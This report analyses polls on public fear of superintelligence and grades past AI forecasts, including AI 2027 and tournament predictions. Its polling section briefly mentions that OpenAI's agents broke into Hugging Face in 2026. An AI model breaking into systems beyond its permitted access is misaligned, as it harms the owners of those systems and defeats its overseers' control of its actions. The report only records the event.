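The Future of Life Institute published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). That month the institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, also organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Respondents had read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, which may have made them think it more likely. But YouGov got similar results in March 2026 when it asked whether any technology would become more intelligent than people. Nineteen per cent said this had already happened, and another 46 per cent thought it likely to happen eventually.

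The American public therefore does not regard superintelligence as science fiction. There is less evidence on whether the public expects an intelligence explosion, but it suggests that most people do not. Bryson Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. The company reported that few respondents, even after being told this, thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The researchers in Grace's surveys were similarly doubtful.

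At least one poll did use the word "singularity". Morning Consult's 2023 *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports that two in five US adults were aware of the concept and about three in five were concerned that AI might reach it. The headline overstates this result, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. Morning Consult defined the singularity as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. This definition leaves out self-improvement and the inability to foresee what follows, so the poll does not measure how many people agree with Good or Vinge.

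### How soon?

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 49 per cent of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, by the autumn of 2030. The researchers in Grace's latest survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2042. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but much of the public seems to expect superintelligence sooner than most researchers do.

The institute summarised this by saying that the public expects such AI "soon", whereas Bryson Gillette emphasised the lack of consensus about dates. Both descriptions fit, because the other half of the sample chose a later date, answered "never" or didn't know. The first option was "already exists", so the 49 per cent presumably includes some people who chose it.

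Answers about whether technology is already more intelligent than people suggest that respondents understand "intelligent" in very different ways. A YouGov poll from about 2024 found that 30 per cent of Americans thought computers were already more intelligent than people. In March 2026, only 19 per cent said this of any technology. The share should have risen, because "any technology" includes computers and AI had improved greatly in the meantime. The two questions most likely prompted people to think of different things.

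Gallup asked about particular tasks instead. In 2026 Americans still thought AI did worse than people at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023, though fewer thought so about driving or financial advice. Some of those who call computers more intelligent may be thinking of speed and memory, in which case their forecasts are poor evidence of when they expect superintelligence in the usual sense.

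### Are people afraid of it?

In May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Eighteen months later, YouGov asked 1,110 adults about AI causing "the end of the human race", and 36 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, MarketingProfs reports. The lower figure may not mean that fear fell, because the first statement is much easier to accept. It describes only a possible threat, and civilisation might collapse without everyone dying.

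Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Amodei had called for slower development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. The combined 73 per cent does not mean that most Americans expect extinction, since an AI researcher who put the chance at 5 per cent, the median in Grace's 2023 survey, could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Politico's answer options are more useful because they grade the risk, although "moderate" could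 mean anything from 5 to 50 per cent.

General unease about AI rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared and has changed little since. McClain and colleagues report that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. It was 52 per cent again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults. Among people under 30, however, the share has kept rising, and a majority are now more concerned than excited.

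The events of the summer seem to have changed these broad attitudes only slightly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, much the same as in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes an Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults for Reuters that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Yet 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

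YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. The questions in these polls were all about AI in general, so the results cannot show whether Musk's and Altman's announcements of the singularity changed anyone's mind.

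### Is the public more alarmed than experts?

On the whole, the public is more worried about AI than experts are. In McClain's surveys, 35 per cent of the public thought AI extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20 per cent of experts. Only 18 per cent of the public called such harm unlikely, compared with 46 per cent of experts. Among the public, 51 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of experts.

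But the experts were more pessimistic on some subjects. They were more likely than the public to think AI would harm elections (61 per cent against 50) and reduce jobs for truck drivers (62 against 33) and lawyers (38 against 23).

The comparison also depends on who counts as an expert. McClain and colleagues included speakers at business events such as the AI Summit New York, and only about 13 per cent of the people they invited took part. The researchers whom Field interviewed about self-improving AI were far more worried. Both of McClain's surveys date from 2024, so they cannot show how experts reacted to the events of 2026.

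The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September poll in which most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about human misuse.

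### Stop, or slow down?

Two polls from September 2026 show how much the answers on offer affect the results. Politico offered two options, and 48 per cent of Americans wanted to pause AI development while 31 per cent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

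Support for stopping was 18 points lower when people could choose a milder option, but 77 per cent still wanted some restraint. A campaigner for a halt would prefer the first poll, while a company that favours a gentle slowdown would prefer the second. Other differences between the polls may have contributed to the gap. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* indicates that Politico's "pause" option described AI as good enough already, which makes a pause sound like less of a sacrifice.

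In Politico's poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 per cent wanted a pause. At least 15 per cent therefore saw that risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work or expect China to ignore it. Others may not have thought hard about what they were agreeing to.

Sponsors can also change a poll's apparent result by how they describe it afterwards. Only 5 per cent of Bryson Gillette's respondents wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, presented this as "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". But 16 per cent were content for companies to develop it, either at full speed or through normal business processes, so Tegmark's 95 per cent includes about 11 per cent of respondents who would let companies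 continue. Another 16 per cent had no clear position.

The institute's more careful figure is that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30 per cent who never want it and 34 per cent who would accept it once it was shown to be safe and controllable.

### Outside the United States

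Politico asked the same questions in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. More than half of adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including nearly two-thirds in Britain, France and Canada. Support for pausing AI development ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. Digi24 describes this support as both a majority and "about half", and the second description is more accurate.

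Unease about AI in daily life is even more widespread. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* describes a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, in which excitement was not the most common response in any of them. Adults in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil were the most concerned. In a separate YouGov survey of nine Western countries, people in the English-speaking countries were consistently more negative than western Europeans. Both surveys measured how people feel about AI as they encounter it now, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone in those countries expects superintelligence.

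### Does it matter more than jobs, privacy or prices?

Americans worry most about familiar harms from AI. In McClain's 2024 survey, 78 per cent were extremely or very concerned about AI being used to impersonate people, 70 per cent about misuse of personal information and 56 per cent about job losses. Concern about jobs has since grown, while general unease has stayed flat. Pew Research Center found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026.

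People rate human control highly when a pollster raises it. In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Shorouk News' *استطلاع*, an Egyptian newspaper's account of the same poll. A similar share wanted the government to protect workers, but only about half considered promoting innovation that important. Respondents could call everything important, so the poll did not force them to choose between controlling AI and addressing economic concerns.

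With open questions, respondents come closer to having to make that choice. For its *Issues Index* (2026), Ipsos asked 1,003 British adults from 1 to 8 July 2026 to name the most important issues facing the country. Immigration came first at 43 per cent, followed by the economy at 30 per cent, and the health service and prices at 22 per cent each. AI was not among the top eleven issues, the lowest of which were education and crime at 11 per cent each.

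A different question produced a very different ranking. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Britain. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Unlike Ipsos, which asked about the present and left people to think of their own answers, Public First asked about the future and named AI. Its respondents may also have been thinking of jobs rather than superintelligence.

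### Is apocalypse an elite concern?

Robbins (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* that fear of an AI catastrophe belongs mainly to elites. He compares it with England in 1009, when King Æthelred ordered three days of national prayer against a Viking army. He says the powerful were preoccupied with the end of the world, while ordinary people dealt with the warlords who reached their villages. His modern example is a group of peers, MPs and a bishop who asked the prime minister to ban superintelligence. He blames rich American lobbyists for their alarm, since he finds little sign of it among their constituents. He notes that people react when surveys mention the dangers of AI, but that the subject had not featured in unprompted surveys such as the Ipsos index.

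The July index supports him on that point, although Ipsos carried it out before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Later figures from Britain's statistics office, the ONS, are consistent with his view. From 7 October to 1 November, 90 per cent of adults called the cost of living an important issue, 79 per cent the health service and 71 per cent the economy. These have been the top three in every survey since 2022. This is weaker evidence than the Ipsos index, because people choose from a list the ONS gives them, and a subject missing from it could not score well.

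But Robbins's evidence concerns what people think about most, not what they believe. In April 2026 King's College London found that 41 per cent of 2,000 people in the UK were afraid of AI and only 24 per cent thought it positive for humanity. Politico's September poll found that British adults were keener on a pause than adults in the other five nations. The peers and MPs may talk about extinction far more than the public does, but many people apparently share the fear.

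Robbins could reply that pollsters who mention the destruction of humanity create some of the fear they measure. The large effects of wording suggest that he would be partly right, and that many people have no firm opinion until asked. Even so, a low ranking among national issues is a poor guide to whether politicians should act. Few people would name air safety as the most important issue facing Britain, but most would expect the government to ground an unsafe aircraft.

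## How have the predictions of sceptics and believers fared?

Many predictions about AI named a date or a checkable result, and a good number of them can now be judged. Until about 2015, the worst errors came from believers, who repeatedly predicted human-level machines that did not arrive. Since then, the worst have come from people who thought particular tasks were decades away. Far fewer predictions about the intelligence explosion itself can be judged, because most believers chose dates still in the future and most doubters gave no dates.

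### Simon, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1965, Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, no machine could drive across a city or hold a conversation. Simon had also misjudged how soon a computer would beat the best human chess players, but chess later gave AI forecasters one of their few successes. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake human experts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) treats this as an exception and describes most earlier attempts to forecast AI as ineffective.

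Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and nobody had created superhuman intelligence. He predicted only the *means* to create it, and the chips and methods of 2023 may turn out to have been enough. But nobody could have checked that in 2023, so read that way, his claim was hardly a prediction. He also gave an outer limit of 2030, which has not passed.

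Kurzweil has made far more checkable forecasts than either of them, and the dispute is about who should grade them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted what life would be like in 2009 and at several later dates. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and found 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, which gave him a success rate of 86 per cent.

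Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true or mostly true. Part of the gap comes from the wording, because Kurzweil often wrote that a device would be common or in routine use without saying how widely it had to be used. Other predictions were plainly wrong, such as his claim that people would dictate most text to computers. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, volunteers judged more than half of them clearly false.

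*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of its five case studies, along with Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Getting about half right is respectable for predictions made ten years ahead. But this gives little support to Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, since most of the predictions concerned gadgets and services and his accuracy fell at longer range.

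One of Kurzweil's predictions has held up better. He has long held that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that none would. The two agreed in advance on rules for the judges, so their dispute, unlike most between believers and sceptics, will have a definite winner.

### Always twenty years away

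Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, looked for a general pattern in a database of 257 AI predictions, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from publications going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts made 62 of the dated predictions, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made 33. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author gave a range.

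The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 non-experts predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were writing. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference.

They also tested the popular joke that AI researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. It did not hold for this group. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had predicted that AI would arrive within five years of their own expected death.

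Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on expert judgement suggests that people predict well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI usually get no such feedback and may wait a lifetime to learn whether they were right.

One weakness of the database is that it records what people chose to publish. Armstrong and Sotala counted Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists as one prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the other known public predictions from before 1980. The poll's results suggest that most researchers then did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The famous early optimism therefore came partly from people inclined to make public predictions, and the less vocal majority were more accurate.

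The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only predictions with fairly early dates could have failed by 2012, so the failed ones were bound to include few that expected a long wait. A prediction of "in twenty years" will also eventually be right for someone who makes it at the right time. An expert who wrote in 2010 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2026 to 2035, which many forecasters now find plausible.

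Experts as a group then became more cautious shortly before the biggest surprises. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys since 1972 on when human-level AI would arrive. Most of the combined forecasts had fallen between 2035 and 2050, but those made after 2016 mostly fell between 2040 and 2070. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the paper, and the dates in Grace's surveys started moving earlier.

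### *AI 2027* so far

The most detailed recent prediction by believers is *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming and then builds superintelligence during 2027. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

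Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, already had some credibility as a forecaster before AI 2027. In 2021 he had written a similar scenario about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. This praise isn't independent, since Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-wrote AI 2027.

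In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, marked their own work.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

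They calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A simple average over all 15 predictions would have given 75 per cent, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead. Most of the story's descriptive claims had held up. For example, AI agents that book trips and order food appeared in 2025, and few people used them. The main exception was AI research, where AI helped a lot with programming but less than the story implied with other work. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the 65 per cent figure to roughly 75 per cent.

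Sceptics had dismissed the scenario well before that. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that even Kokotajlo now thought it would probably not arrive this decade.

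Within three months, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, after METR had published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, five months ahead of the original scenario.

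They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

Their own model had been far too cautious. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. This counts against those who dismissed the group as incurable alarmists. It also shows that precise dates from such a model deserve little trust, since the forecast moved about two years later and then back again in twenty months. The latest revision relies more on METR's study, which examined only one company, than on any other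 evidence.

Other people who followed the same evidence were less convinced. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and thinks the forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier. Naam says AI forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate", but argues that extending their charts would mean that by 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person years. OpenAI's records of real work show nothing close to that. The tasks that AI can complete in a company's daily research are much shorter than *AI 2027* predicted they would be by now.

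A second forecast from the same circle also has a mixed record. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his main predictions and finds three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fade away. This matters for his argument about keeping AI out of rival countries' hands, because a government cannot guard a model that anyone can download.

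### Tasks that were supposed to take decades

In 1997, after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before one beat people at Go. A computer did so 19 years later. Hut was not an AI researcher, but the AI researchers in Grace's first survey made errors of similar size in 2016. Their median date for AI to match the best contestants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, was about 2050, but AI did so by the end of 2025. They gave 2026 for writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade, which ChatGPT could do by 2023.

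The researchers were too optimistic about folding laundry, however. In the same survey, they expected a robot to do it as well and as quickly as a shop assistant in less than six years, but no robot could by 2022. They seem to have misjudged which tasks are hard for machines as much as how fast machines would improve. They also expected AI to routinely choose and prove publishable theorems by about 2059. AI has only partly reached that milestone, because people still chose most of the problems it solved in 2026.

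The clearest test of the doubters is a 2022 forecasting tournament, because they gave probabilities for specific outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their probabilities with what AI later did. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading mathematics contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The other three outcomes in the table are scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY).

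| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3 per cent chance happens about once in 43 tries, so one such event does not refute the forecast. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, even though language models were behind all four. The experts did better than the superforecasters, giving the olympiad result nearly four times the probability, although they too thought it very unlikely.

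The forecasters underestimated AI, but they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

A simple rule that extended the current trend beat most individual forecasters over the tournament's 38 settled questions, as it had in chess. A rule that assumed no change also did well, mostly because many questions were about rare disasters that did not happen. Neither result helps forecasters choose between conflicting trends, which is the problem for anyone forecasting an intelligence explosion.

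The scores did not settle the larger argument. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

When asked in January 2026 for the hardest problem AI could solve, the mathematician Daniel Litt offered olympiad gold as a good baseline, along with a few open problems that AI had helped to settle (Epoch AI, *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*). That description remained fair for about half a year. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* lists the results that followed in July, including the refutation of a 153-year-old conjecture. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten advances on long-standing problems, which it estimated had cost about $2,000 in computing.

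On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that AI had fully solved 63 per cent of them and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. An average problem took the equivalent of three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026), so the released solutions cover roughly one in eleven. Litt's other point, in the title of his interview, was that AI's mathematical ability was still very uneven. Given this success rate, that point has held up better than his baseline.

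The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was the most striking surprise. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem to explain why nobody can forecast insight. They argued that people can estimate how long a large engineering project will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in about 2035.

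An AI company can make its results look better by announcing only its successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoids this bias by ranking open problems according to how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. The paper also found no sign that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. These made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

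The Remote Labor Index covers messier work than mathematics. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same comparison. AI still failed on most of the projects, but the rise over thirteen months showed that the first score was not proof that AI was decades from doing paid work.

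AI systems have also caught up with human forecasters. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. On a separate set of questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which Metaculus treated as a tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

### What a hit or a miss proves

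These results refute every claim that the tasks in question were decades away. They make the White House's 2016 claim that general AI was at least decades away harder to defend, but they don't refute it, because AI still cannot do everything a person can and two decades from 2016 is 2036.

They also do not prove that an explosion has begun. A test score measures how good AI has become, not whether AI did the research that improved it. A fixed test can make steady progress look explosive. For example, if the difficulty of the freelance projects follows a bell curve and AI's ability rises by the same amount every thirteen months, a success rate that went from 2.5 to 41 per cent in one such period would have been about 0.01 per cent one period earlier and would reach about 94 per cent one period later.

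The mathematical results have the same limitation. AI solved dozens of famous problems within months, perhaps because its ability passed the level they required, and human researchers could have raised it to that level. Finding out whether AI caused the acceleration requires looking inside the companies, as METR did. Yudkowsky, like Dwarkesh Patel, expects the methods that worked in mathematics to work on improving AI too. That is much less certain for choosing between expensive experiments than for work with quick, clear tests.

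Believers' missed dates are equally weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Good was wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but his argument concerns what happens after people build one, so the missed date did not test it. It would count against the argument if AI took over nearly all AI research and progress then failed to speed up. This has not been tested, because people still direct the research.

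Each missed date is still evidence against the method that produced it, and sixty years of them are a good reason to distrust confident dates. Believers who move the deadline every time without changing their reasoning make their claim impossible to test. So do sceptics who switch to a harder task each time AI does something they said it would never do.

Several open predictions can soon be checked. Marcus's denial runs until January 2029, Kurzweil's bet with Kapor until the end of that year and Vinge's outer limit until 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 per cent.

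The forecast by Lifland and colleagues has the first deadline and may be the hardest to judge. They count a superhuman AI researcher as having arrived when a company *would rather* do without its human scientists, a preference that outsiders cannot observe and that the company may not want to admit. They also exempt a deliberate slowdown, which several companies were calling for by the end of 2026. If 2027 passes with no clear sign of such an AI, people will probably disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or the warning worked.
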